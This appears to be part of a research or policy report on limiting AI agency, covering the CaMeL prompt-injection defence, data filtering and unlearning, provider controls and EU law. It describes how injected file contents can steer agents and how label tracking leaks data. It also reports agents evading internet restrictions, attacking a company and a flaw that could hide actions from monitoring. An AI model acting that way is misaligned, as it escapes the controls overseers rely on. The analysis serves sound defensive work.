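Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model would defeat it. He still thought it was better than asking the user to approve every action, because people soon learn to click "OK" without reading.

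The pattern also doesn't prevent the quarantined model from returning wrong data. Suppose the user wants to send Bob a document, and the quarantined model has to find his email address in the user's meeting notes. If it returns the wrong address, the document goes to a stranger, even though the privileged model planned every step correctly. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues at Google DeepMind pointed this out in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025) and proposed a system called CaMeL to fix it.

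### One request, step by step

In CaMeL, the planning model writes a complete program before either model reads any untrusted text. The program is in a restricted form of Python, which language models already write well, and a purpose-built interpreter runs it (Willison 2025, *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*).

Suppose the user types "Send Bob the address in my notes", meaning the address of a restaurant. The planning model sees this sentence and a description of the available tools, and might write:

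```
notes = read_notes()
place = ask_quarantined_model("Find the restaurant's address", notes)
bob   = find_contact("Bob")
send_email(recipient=bob, body=place)
```

The interpreter attaches labels, called *capabilities*, to every value. They record where the value came from and who may read it, and any value computed from others inherits their labels. The restaurant's address therefore still counts as coming from the notes, even though the quarantined model wrote it out. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the call against a policy. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which proposes an extension of the design, describes these policies as Python functions that inspect the call and its arguments, then allow or deny the call.

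| Step | What the quarantined model can change |
|---|---|
| Read the notes | Nothing |
| Find the address | The value it returns |
| Look up Bob | Nothing |
| Send the email | The text of the email, but not the recipient or the number of emails |

The quarantined model might return the wrong street, or a sentence asking for a copy to be sent to Carol. Bob would receive that text in his email, but Carol would receive nothing, because the program's only send instruction is addressed to Bob. This would be true even if the quarantined model had strong goals of its own.

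If Bob's email address were also in the notes, the program would have to get the recipient from the quarantined model too. A policy that accepts only trusted recipients would then stop the email or ask the user to approve the address. This closes the gap in the earlier pattern, as long as the user notices a wrong address. A policy might also let only the user see the notes, and then even the original, harmless request would need her approval.

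### What the interpreter guarantees

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, call CaMeL's basic guarantee *control-flow integrity*. It means that the user's request and other trusted information determine in advance which tool calls the program can make and in what order. ReAct offers no such guarantee, because its model *M* chooses each action after reading everything so far:

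*a*ₜ = *M*(*u*, *v*₁, …, *v*ₜ₋₁),

where *u* is the request and *v*₁, *v*₂ and so on are the results of earlier steps. In CaMeL, the planning model *P* first turns the request into a program *π*, which the interpreter then follows:

*π* = *P*(*u*), *a*ₜ = *π*(*v*₁, …, *v*ₜ₋₁).

The results still affect what the program does, because it can contain conditions such as "if the notes give no address, ask the user". A false value can send the program down the wrong branch, but only one that the planning model wrote before anything read the notes.

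The strength of this guarantee depends on how many branches there are. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. CaMeL's programs averaged 3.7 branches on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office tasks. The programs for using a screen averaged 39.7, because the planning model had to prepare for pop-ups, failed clicks and pages that might already be open.

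Four yes-or-no branches allow between 5 and 16 paths through a program, depending on their arrangement, while forty allow between 41 and about a trillion. A program with branches for more situations can therefore give the quarantined model's answers much more influence over what happens.

In the extreme case, the program becomes an ordinary agent. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, ran CaMeL without policies on a task that told the assistant to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. In two runs, the planning model wrote a loop with a branch for every tool, so the file's contents could determine each action even though the interpreter followed the program exactly.

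The labels can also miss private information. Suppose a program sets a variable to "free" and changes it to "busy" only if a private diary shows an appointment. The interpreter marks the variable as private only if it makes the change. If the diary is empty, the variable stays unmarked, so the program can send the word "free" to anyone, even though it reveals that the diary is empty. Garby and colleagues found this kind of error in CaMeL's label tracking, and they note that no theorem shows the tracking is sound. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) credits CaMeL with "provable security", which seems too strong for the current system.

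### What the protection costs

AgentDojo has 97 ordinary tasks in simulated office, banking, Slack and travel settings, plus tests that place hostile instructions in what the assistant reads. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* reports that an assistant solves 77% of the tasks with CaMeL and 84% without it. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) gives a lower figure for CaMeL of 67%. For the older model GPT-4o, *Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) compares CaMeL's published score of 53.6% with 83.0% without a defence.

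Later reruns found larger losses. *SecureClaw* (2026) adapted the released code to test it against a rival design, and *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) tried four recent models with and without policies. Garby and colleagues made the same comparison on the banking tasks.

| Rerun | Tasks CaMeL solved | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| SecureClaw, all tasks | 29 of 97 | 59 with SecureClaw's own design |
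| Language-Based Agent Control, Slack tasks | 4 to 6 of 21 with policies | 13 to 17 without policies |
| Garby and colleagues, 16 banking tasks run three times | 18 of 48 with policies | About twice as many without policies |

The adaptation may account for part of SecureClaw's low figure. The other two reruns show that policies reduce an assistant's usefulness far more than the headline result suggests. Some legitimate tasks require actions that a strict policy forbids. To pay a bill, for example, an assistant has to take the account number from a file that someone else wrote.

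Splitting the models lowers performance even without policies. Peters-Gill and colleagues gave each agent in a team its own CaMeL, with no policies, and tested the teams on industrial maintenance tasks. The share of tasks solved fell by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Most failures occurred because the planning model had to commit to a program before seeing any data. An ordinary agent can add a step when it finds an unexpected result, whereas CaMeL can only follow branches that the planning model wrote into the program.

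CaMeL also uses more computation. Debenedetti and colleagues report 2.82 times as much input text and 2.73 times as much output. But the reading is easier than the planning. As Willison notes, a small model on the user's own machine could do the reading, and the company that runs the planning model would then never see her notes.

Someone also has to write the policies and keep them up to date. Tallam and Miller, who work at a security company, warn that an organisation with hundreds of tools would accumulate inconsistent and duplicated rules. Where the policies require the user's approval, users again click "approve" out of fatigue, which Willison wanted to avoid.

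In exchange, none of the 629 attacks on CaMeL in SecureClaw's rerun succeeded. But that result doesn't show whether CaMeL's structure or the model's training stopped them. GPT-5.5 also had no failures in 949 attacked runs without CaMeL. Bhagwatkar and colleagues, whose paper concludes that the benchmark's attacks are too weak, reached zero with a second model that cleaned up whatever the tools returned. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against treating GPT-5.5's score as general immunity, because larger contests with adaptive attackers have found weaknesses in every leading model. The case for CaMeL therefore depends more on the structure of the program than on its test scores.

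### Later designs

Several groups have tried to keep the guarantee while recovering some of the lost ability. Foerster and colleagues' version for computer screens retained up to 57% of the performance of leading models. Garby and colleagues built a small programming language with machine-checked proofs for its label tracking. Their planning model can explicitly mark a piece of untrusted data as acceptable, such as the account number on a bill. Their agent, with its checks always on, solved about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did without policies. It resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks, and both failures came from a task in which the user had asked it to make whatever payment a file specified.

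In *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026) dropped the split between planning and reading. Their agent may read untrusted text and react to it, but must express every action as Scala code. Before the code runs, a compiler rejects any that could leak confidential data. The design assumes that the model writing the code may be hostile. Odersky and colleagues report no significant loss of performance.

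Products in use take looser approaches. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) gives the example of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which combines a model's assessment of each action, permission rules, and an optional sandbox that the operating system enforces.

### A restricted model inside an agent

CaMeL limits one model by its architecture, but the system around that model is still an agent, because it carries out a plan to get the user what she asked for.

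The sales manager's program would easily fit inside CaMeL. The planning model could write the drafts and the program, and the quarantined model could estimate each draft's chance of winning a renewal. A policy that treats existing clients as trusted recipients might well allow the email.

Control-flow integrity also gives no protection against the planning model. If post-training had given that model a goal of its own, it could write a program to pursue it, and only the policies could stop the program. *CaMeLoT* notes that policies can block some harmful calls even when the plan is corrupt, but CaMeL's policies apply to one call at a time. The extension uses temporal logic, which can express rules about the order of events, such as "send nothing outside the company after opening the payroll file".

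The limit on the quarantined model is much firmer. LawZero's audited scaffold needs accurate estimates from its Predictor to block harmful answers, whereas CaMeL gives the quarantined model no tools, however wrong or hostile its answers are. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* considers the objection that a sufficiently capable model will find a flaw in whatever confines it, and replies that past failures do not show containment to be inherently ineffective. The objection still matters, because the limit depends on the interpreter's code enforcing it correctly.

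The limit can also disappear when someone connects several protected assistants. Peters-Gill and colleagues studied teams in which one agent gives instructions to another. If the first agent includes text from an untrusted file in its message, the second agent's planning model reads that text as part of a trusted request. Each agent follows its program correctly, but the file has influenced what the team does. Their remedy is to send instructions and data separately and hide the data from the second planning model. Whoever connects the agents has to build in this separation.

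The same experiments show that the limit has little to do with the model's weights. In each test, Peters-Gill and colleagues used a single model, such as GPT-5.5, both to plan and to read, so the same weights chose which tools to use in one call and could only return a value in another. Anyone with access to the model could write their own program that lets it choose tools, and leave out the interpreter.

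## Which released models resist being turned into agents

A developer can keep an interpreter like CaMeL's in place only while it runs the model itself. Once the developer publishes the weights, making the model *open-weight*, anyone who downloads them can choose the scaffold and train the model further, and the developer can't recall the copies. Any remaining limit has to be in the model, either because its structure doesn't allow it to take certain inputs or produce certain outputs, or because it never learned certain things.

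### Models for a single subject

Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 takes a protein's amino acid sequence, written in an alphabet of 20 letters, and predicts the positions of the protein's atoms. The sales manager's program can't use it, because the model can't take an email as input or return a judgement about a client.

A program can still use it to pursue a goal about proteins. Suppose a chemist wants a protein with a particular shape. The program starts with a random chain of 100 amino acids, tries all 1,900 ways of changing one of them, and keeps

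*s*\* = arg min *d*(*f*(*s*), target),

where *f*(*s*) is the shape the model predicts for chain *s*, and *d* measures how far that shape is from the target. It repeats this until no single change helps. If the program then orders the protein from an automated laboratory and uses the measurements to choose the next one, the whole system is an agent, though one that can only propose chains of amino acids. If the laboratory rejects the order because of an unpaid invoice, the program stops unless its programmer wrote code for that case. A language model in the same position could read the rejection and write to the accounts department.

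A weather model takes the state of the atmosphere and returns its state a few hours later. For longer forecasts, a program feeds each output back in, so the model runs in a loop without being an agent. Suppose many runs from slightly different starting states give a 20% chance of frost, and frost on ungritted roads would cause accidents costing £80,000. The expected cost of not gritting is 0.2 × £80,000 = £16,000. Gritting costs £10,000, so a council's program sends out the lorries. The model supplied only the chance of frost, so the programmer had to supply both costs and the fact that grit prevents accidents. The predictor in the email program, by contrast, estimates the effect of each action itself.

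LawZero's Predictor also returns only a number, but it accepts questions on any subject, so a program can use it to steer almost anything. A narrow model is limited in its questions and knowledge as well as its answers, and this narrowness is the strongest architectural limit a released model can have. Further training is unlikely to remove it without a lot of compute. Someone could attach new input and output layers to a weather model and train it on English text, but they would probably gain little over training a new language model.

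These models lack generality. AlphaFold can't explain in words why a protein folds as it does, and a weather model can't forecast an election, but people who propose non-agentic AI usually want a system that can do both. Narrow models can also be used as parts of an agent. An agent built on a language model can call AlphaFold as a tool, and the resulting system is as general as the language model alone and better at biology.

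### Leaving a subject out of the training data

A developer could instead train a general model but leave some material out of its training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tried this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), leaving out biology that might help someone make a biological weapon. They measured the results with a public benchmark of related but fairly harmless questions.

Their stronger filter discarded every document with at least two keywords from a list. This removed 8.4% of the documents from the main stage of training and 9.4% from a later stage that used higher-quality text. In a weaker version, a classifier rechecked the flagged documents in the later stage and kept about half of them. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training. The models had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

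The filtered models scored about the same as random guessing when they had to rate each answer without seeing the others. They did somewhat better on ordinary multiple-choice questions. O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss of general knowledge, common sense or reading comprehension.

The filtered models also showed substantial resistance to further training on the missing subject, through 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times what safeguards added after training could withstand. Further training on unrelated text quickly weakened those safeguards but did not restore the filtered knowledge.

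Still, 300 million tokens is only about 1/1,800 of what the models originally trained on, and O'Brien and colleagues agree that this is not much. They expect good training data to be the harder thing to obtain, since the benchmark and its accompanying collections of text cost over $200,000 to make. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) points out that even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. The two estimates are compatible because the higher one is for data and the lower one is for computing.

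The filtered models lacked the removed facts but could still use them when the prompt supplied them. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions and supplied each with a scientific abstract that contained the answer, and the filtered models did well. Adding *circuit breaking*, a safeguard that scrambles a model's internal processing of a chosen subject, prevented this. However, no defence the researchers tested withstood the combination of further training and supplied text.

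Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. The largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. With whole documents filtered, the equivalent figure was about 1/30. The filtered models became slightly worse at biology but not at more distant subjects.

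This effect grew with model size. But larger filtered models also needed less further training, as a share of their original training, to catch up with an unfiltered model. That share fell faster for models treated with a leading method of removing knowledge after training, so filtering's advantage over that method grew with size.

### Removing something after training

*Unlearning* means training a finished model to lose a specific ability or piece of knowledge. It is attractive because the developer doesn't have to train a new model from scratch, but *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) concludes that it tends to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it. Even when unlearning succeeds, a prompt can supply the missing knowledge to a model that learns well from context. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that the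 best tamper-resistant methods last for several hundred steps of hostile training.

Some developers have begun to test their models this way. OpenAI trained versions of its open-weight gpt-oss models for harmful purposes and reported that they stayed below its thresholds for high capability. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes this result but lists the real-world effectiveness of such safeguards as a key evidence gap. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* reports no other known case of a developer disclosing such a test before releasing a leading open-weight model.

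A different approach is to choose during training which parameters store a subject. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) tests a method that ties each of several subjects to its own set of parameters, which the developer can later switch off. A company could then release a copy of the model without the parameters for virology, for example. This might work for a subject, but it would work for agency only if agency could also be confined to its own set of parameters.

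### From a subject to agency

Facts about viruses appear in a small share of human writing, while descriptions of people pursuing goals appear in most of it, including novels, news reports, court judgments, repair manuals and emails. A filter that removed all such text would leave little for a general model to learn from.

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering training data works for precise knowledge found in a small subset of documents, but not for propensities, such as using toxic language or trying to comply with harmful requests. They proposed this to explain why other researchers had found that models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to manipulate. In their own tests of such models, filtering did not consistently improve resistance to further training. They offer the distinction as speculation, but if it holds, filtering may not remove agency, because pursuing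 a goal seems more like a propensity than a fact.

A model also needs a representation of goals to explain what people do. For example, explaining why a shop cut its prices before Christmas requires some idea of what the owner wanted. LawZero's contextualisation therefore keeps text about goals and attributes it to its writers. A developer would want to remove the model's tendency or ability to act on goals, but no list of keywords can separate that from the ability to describe them.

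A narrower filter could remove only records of AI agents at work, which consist of commands, results and further commands. The closest evidence on this comes from *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (Qin, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which tested a 30-billion-parameter model on 500 real software problems at several points in its training. A scaffold gave the model the first three steps of another model's attempt and let it continue, without changing its weights.

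Before the model had trained on any agent records, it already solved 10% of the problems, and 97% of its tool calls were valid. But only 36% of its attempts produced a repair that the software could apply. After the next stage of training, which introduced agent records, that figure rose to 64% and the model solved 27% of the problems. That stage also increased the length of text the model trained on at once from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens, so Qin and colleagues can't tell how much of the improvement came from the records.

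Leaving out the records might therefore have made the model a worse agent, but it would still have been able to act. The scaffold's three opening steps helped, and ordinary web text probably supplied the rest, since it contains plenty of command-line logs. Anyone with the weights can also explain a tool in the prompt, and ReAct's three commands take only a few lines to describe. The models in *Deep Ignorance* could use a passage about a subject they had not been trained on, which suggests that a model could use a manual for an unfamiliar tool. However, answering one question about a passage is easier than following a manual through 30 steps.

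The difficulty of obtaining training data does much less to prevent a released model from being turned into an agent than to prevent it from learning hazardous biology. Assembling hazardous biology data requires experts, whereas every working agent produces records of its own actions that can be used for training.

### Forgetting how to use tools

Cheng and Amiri (2025), in *Tool Unlearning for Tool-Augmented LLMs*, introduced the task of making a model forget specific tools it has learned to use, for example because a tool has become insecure or its maker has withdrawn it. The model is meant to keep using its other tools, so success would not make it less of an agent in general.

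Tools can also undo other kinds of unlearning. A model trained to forget a fact may look it up once it has a search tool. *Forgotten in Weights, Recovered by Tools* (2026) calls this tool-mediated recovery. The paper's remedy is to train the model not to search for the forgotten fact and to reward normal tool use on other subjects, so that the agent keeps its ability to find other information.

The most complete loss of tool use in these studies was unintended. *Awakening the Sleeping Agent* (Chung, Lin and colleagues, 2026) examined Goedel-Prover-V2, a version of the general model Qwen3-32B further trained on 1.8 million examples of formal mathematics. The original model made correct tool calls on 89% of a benchmark's basic tests. After the further training, it succeeded on under 5%, even with explicit instructions to use tools.

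A small amount of further training on a single mathematical search tool brought back most of the specialised model's agentic ability. The model also recovered its use of unrelated tools in a different format. Chung and colleagues conclude that specialisation had suppressed the ability without erasing it. They did not test whether the specialised model could still explain things outside mathematics, so the result doesn't show that a model can lose tool use while keeping general understanding.

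A model that loses the ability to call tools can also remain usable in an agent. The email program sends the mail itself, so it would work equally well with such a model, provided the model could still evaluate emails.

Broad abilities may be difficult to remove without damaging others. *SCALPEL* (2026) tests a method for removing one language ability at a time from a model with a billion parameters. Across 24 tasks, the model kept most of its other abilities, but the method may have removed too much when the target was a general ability such as dialogue or producing text. Acting towards a goal draws on planning, memory and knowledge of consequences, so it is probably a broad ability too.

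### An experiment that would test it

None of these studies removed agentic ability from a general model while preserving its ability to explain. A literature search found no experiment that did, though one may exist. A good test would require training several models from scratch with the same size, amount of text and context length, and varying only the content of the training text.

| Model | Training text |
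|---|---|
| Full | Everything |
| Without agent records | No logs of commands and results, and no step-by-step records of someone carrying out a task |
| Random cut | An equal amount of text removed at random |
| Retold | The same records, rewritten as accounts of what someone did and why |

Where a filter removed text, researchers would add other text to keep the total equal. Comparing the second model with the third would show whether removing the records had an effect beyond that of removing some text. The fourth model would show whether a model can learn to explain actions without learning to continue them.

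The researchers would then test explanation and action on the same material. Each model might explain why a piece of software fails and predict whether a proposed repair would pass the software's tests. It would also try to repair the software, in several scaffolds and with a manual for the tools in the prompt. Without both tests, a model might appear less agentic only because it knew less about software.

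Finally, they would measure how much training on agent records each model needed to act as well as the full model. Developers would have a limit worth building into a released model if the model without agent records explained as well as the random-cut model, solved far fewer problems in every scaffold, and caught up only after further training equal to a tenth of its original training. If it caught up after 1/1,800 of its original training, the amount of further training tested in *Deep Ignorance*, the limit would be little more than an inconvenience.

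Even the best result would leave one route open. Suppose another program writes candidate repairs, of which 10% work. The model can't write repairs, but it recognises 90% of the working ones and wrongly accepts 5% of the others. The share of accepted repairs that work is

(0.10 × 0.90) / (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.05) ≈ 0.67.

A scaffold that submits an accepted repair would succeed two times in three, compared with one time in ten if it picked a candidate at random. The developer could prevent this only by making the model worse at predicting what a repair will do, which would also leave it unable to explain much about the software.

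## Limits set by providers and by law

A company that keeps a model's weights on its own servers can restrict the model after training, but the publisher of an open-weight model cannot. The company can remove tools, require approval for certain actions, monitor customers' requests, or switch the model off. In September 2026, OpenAI applied this kind of limit to its own research.

### OpenAI's pause on tool use

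On 20 September, an agent in an OpenAI training run got around the company's restrictions on internet access. OpenAI stopped that run and then decided to "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*. *Inference* means running a model to get output from it.

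OpenAI's conditions for resuming were to confirm that it had closed the gap and to do more red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026) includes a vaguer public statement, in which OpenAI promised to resume only when confident that it had additional safeguards. An outsider could at least partly check whether OpenAI had met the first two conditions, but not whether it had met the vaguer one. The company also expected to have to pause again as AI develops.

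The wording of the pause allowed even the most capable models to answer questions without tools. Customers could also keep using agents. *OpenAI DevDay 2026* (Shivam, 2026) reports that on 29 September OpenAI launched Dots, always-on agents that run on its GPT-6 Astra model and have their own cloud computer and browser. OpenAI later named reinforcement learning and "internal inference of our frontier models" as the work it had restarted (quoted in The Tribune, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*). So the pause seems to have covered OpenAI's research and not its products. It is unclear whether Astra itself counted among the "most capable models", since OpenAI also had newer ones in development.

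A similar pause in the summer also applied only to research. After OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped frontier models in its research clusters from doing any work that could execute code or use internet tools. It later restored a narrower way to execute code and reviewed each job before letting it resume, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that work on customer products continued throughout.

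The September pause ended on 1 October, but OpenAI did not announce this until 23 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company had tightened its security and barred internet access. OpenAI's figure of 11 days is measured from the incident. The wider pause began on 25 September, according to the Los Angeles Times, and lasted about six days. In October, METR and Redwood Research, another organisation that evaluates AI safety, disclosed that they had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. One of these could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

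The pause was a deployment limit because it changed who could run the models and with which tools, but not the models' weights. A model that could use a browser in early September still had that ability in October. OpenAI imposed and lifted the limit without needing anyone else's agreement.

OpenAI did make one lasting change: it abandoned training of the model involved in the incident. According to IANS, it did so even though the training reward had correctly penalised the behaviour. The penalty hadn't prevented the behaviour, and OpenAI fell back on taking away access. A single incident can't show how often such penalties fail, but it does explain why a company would want a limit that works even if training fails.

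The ban on internet access that followed is closer to an architectural limit, because the network blocks the connection whatever the model writes. But the restriction that failed in September was also of this kind, and it depended on code that had a gap.

### What a provider can see

OpenAI could enforce its pause because it ran both the models and the scaffolds around them. For customers, it often runs only the model. If the sales manager's program runs on her firm's own server, the provider sees only ten questions and ten numbers each morning. The program gives the model no tools, so a rule against tool use would not apply to it, however broadly the provider defined the term. Disabling the official tool-calling feature would not help much either, because a scaffold like ReAct can read commands from ordinary text.

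Every scaffold still needs the model's answers, and the provider can refuse to give them. In November 2026, OpenAI announced a central system that can cut off the output of any model job in its research infrastructure. Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos* explains that the company put this control where the models run because many teams write the experiment code and change it often. The same reasoning applies to customers, who can leave any check out of their own programs but still need the provider's model.

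A provider that forbids unsupervised agents has to identify the customers who run them before it can refuse them service. Suppose 1,000 of its million customers break the rule. A detector that catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would report 950 real cases and 9,990 false ones. The provider would have to investigate more than ten innocent customers for each one who broke the rule. The email program would be especially hard to detect, since a manager who reads every answer might ask the same ten questions.

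Monitoring is easier inside a company, which can see a model's actions as well as its text. Help Net Security describes a system at OpenAI that inspects model activity during training and evaluation with tools, and checks actions for signs such as unauthorised access. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes, and estimates that the system adds about 20% to the computing needed for whatever it monitors. A provider would need a similar amount of extra computing to monitor a model in an outside scaffold, but would see less of the model's activity.

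### Outside scaffolds

Providers can also use accounts and prices to decide which outside scaffolds are practical. OpenAI, for example, now lets people sign in with a ChatGPT account to OpenClaw, an agent program made outside the company, according to 衡宇's *OpenAI光速上新GPT-6.1 Sol！一晚上25项更新，都在这里了* (2026). The new login also lets subscribers spend their ChatGPT allowance in the products of 16 partners, according to 赛博禅心's *OpenAI年度发布会实录* (2026). OpenAI announced the login on 29 September, while its own research models were still on hold.

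The allowance matters because a loop can use far more of a model than a person can. Someone who sends 40 messages a day uses a modest share of a flat-rate plan. A program that sends one every 30 seconds makes 2,880 requests a day, 72 times as many. A provider can exclude such programs from the plan and charge for each request, which discourages them without banning them. Prices limit the volume of requests, but a program can be agentic with very few, as the email program is with only ten a day.

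At the same event, OpenAI published the code of the harness behind Dots and Codex, its programming agent. Anyone can now copy and alter the harness, but the model stays with OpenAI, which is the reverse of an open-weight release. Users of Dots can require the agent to ask before it takes certain actions. A programmer could delete such a step from a copy of the harness, but the copy would still have to call a model, and if it used OpenAI's, the company could close the programmer's account.

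| Lever | Hosted model | Downloaded model |
|---|---|---|
| Tools that the provider runs | The provider can withdraw them, though customers can supply their own | Users supply their own |
| Approval before an action | Holds in the provider's own product | Anyone can delete it |
| Monitoring | The provider sees questions and answers, but often not the resulting actions | The developer sees nothing |
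| Account rules and prices | The provider can refuse service or charge more | Only licence terms remain, which the developer would have to enforce in court |
| Release | The provider can delay or withdraw the model | The developer can delay it but not recall it |

Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) reports that OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September. The model had become more persistent in completing tasks but "didn't quite meet the bar" because of the risk of unauthorised behaviour. Soares expected such persistence to come with goal-directed behaviour.

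LawZero's planned limits on what the public may ask Scientist AI would belong in the middle column of the table.

### How European law treats autonomy

A law can bind a provider that would rather not limit itself. The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act, adopted in 2024, separates models from systems much as this report does. According to one of its recitals, a model is an essential component of an AI system but becomes a system only when someone adds further parts, such as a user interface. The Act defines an AI system as one designed to operate with "varying levels of autonomy". Autonomy is therefore part of what the Act regulates, but it is not on the Act's list of banned practices.

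The Act deals with autonomy mainly in its rules for deciding which general-purpose models pose a *systemic risk*, meaning a risk of large-scale harm across the EU. It presumes that a model has the relevant capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The European Commission can also designate models below that threshold, using the criteria in Annex XIII. These include the model's size, training data, types of input and output, and number of users. Another criterion, on tests of the model's capabilities, includes its "level of autonomy" and the tools it has access to.

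Under Annex XIII, autonomy and tools are evidence of how dangerous a model is. If the Commission designates the model, the provider has to evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft, but does not have to make it less autonomous. The phrase about tools is also a problem because a customer can change a model's tools after the assessment by writing a scaffold.

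The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), a voluntary code that independent experts drafted to help providers comply with the Act, partly solves this. Its chapter on safety and security sorts the sources of systemic risk into capabilities (such as operating autonomously, planning over long periods and using tools), propensities (such as pursuing goals and resisting changes to them) and affordances (such as access to tools and the degree of human oversight). These categories resemble LawZero's division of agency into intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances, and Bengio was one of the chairs who led the drafting.

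Under the Code, providers should also test the model with scaffolding and tools that match its expected use, and try as hard to bring out its abilities as a realistic attacker would. They must therefore consider what others might build around the model, and can't rely on its good behaviour in a chat window. But they can only test scaffolds that exist or that they think of.

For deployed systems, the Act bases its duties on a system's purpose, not its autonomy. A program that screens job applicants will usually count as high-risk. Once the duties for such systems apply, its designers must let a person oversee it, override its output and stop it. They must also help that person resist the tendency to trust it too readily. These duties probably would not apply to the email program, even though it acts without supervision, because persuading clients to renew is not on the list of high-risk uses.

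### Proposals to limit autonomy itself

Some researchers want to restrict autonomy directly. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), who worked at Hugging Face, argue that the risk to people grows as they hand more control to an AI system. They define five levels of autonomy by how much of a program the model controls.

| Level | What the model controls |
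|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing, as the program only displays the output |
| Router | Which of several paths the program takes |
| Tool call | Which function the program runs, and with what inputs |
| Multi-step agent | Whether the program continues, and with which step |
| Fully autonomous agent | The program itself, because the model writes and runs new code |

"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed" opposes only the highest level of autonomy and accepts that partly autonomous systems can be worth their risks. One of its examples is a false alarm in 1980, when American computers indicated that about 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. People found the mistake by comparing the warning with other systems, but an agent with authority to respond might not have caught it.

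The levels are easy to apply because an inspector can read them off the code. But they measure who controls the program's steps, not whether anything selects outputs for their effects. In the email program, the steps are fixed and the model returns only numbers, which the program uses to choose a draft. It is therefore a router at most, even though it selects emails every day to win renewals. A model that writes and runs its own code would reach the top of the table even if it only sorted a spreadsheet on an isolated computer. Mitchell and colleagues partly avoid this second problem by reserving "fully autonomous" for systems whose code goes beyond constraints that people set in advance, but the inspector then has to judge the constraints as well as the code.

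Anthony Aguirre, who leads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, argues in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) that AI is most dangerous when it combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence. He wants developers to build tools that lack at least one of these, such as AlphaFold, which lacks generality. His scheme sets stricter requirements for systems that rate highly on more of the three properties, and a system that rates highly on all three would need approval before training and again before deployment.

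He would also ban training runs above 10²⁷ operations, and systems that perform more than 10²⁰ operations a second, until governments agree to lift the caps. The first cap is 100 times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Computing power is much easier to measure than autonomy, and the caps would apply whatever scaffold someone built around a model. But the caps limit how capable a system can become, and a model just below them could be run in a loop as an agent as easily as any other.

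The tiers are weakest where a system goes from having two of the three properties (autonomy, generality and intelligence) to having all three. A predictor that answers questions on any subject could be general and intelligent but have little autonomy. A customer who runs it in a loop supplies the autonomy, and might create a system in the strictest tier with ten lines of code. By then the predictor has already been trained, so it is too late to require approval before training.

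### What an inspector would measure

If the law applies to the model, an inspector can examine one product instead of thousands of deployments. But a model's level of autonomy depends on the harness it runs in. GPT-6 Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 in two harnesses were 37 points apart. If a law set a limit between two such scores, the same model would pass or fail depending on which harness the inspector used. Even if it passed, a customer could later write a harness that raised its score above the limit.

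If the law applies to the deployed system, the inspector can see what it is permitted to do and which of its actions nobody approved. She could also adapt Kenton and colleagues' test for agents. She would connect the email program to simulated clients who renew when offered discounts, then replace them with clients who leave when offered discounts, and give the program access to their replies. If it stops offering discounts, it is choosing emails for their results. A program that sends the same discount on the first of every month would keep sending it.

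This test treats the model and the code as one unit, so it detects agentic behavior that arises when a neutral predictor runs in a loop. The result would not show what the same model would do in a different loop. Testing each system would also take time, and nobody is required to tell an inspector about a ten-line program on an office computer.

Neither inspection reveals how the developer trained the model. An inspector would need the training code and records, which only the developer has, to find out whether training rewarded outputs for their effects. A complete check for agency in this report's sense would therefore involve at least the developer and whoever runs the model, and the developer of an open-weight model may not know who runs it.

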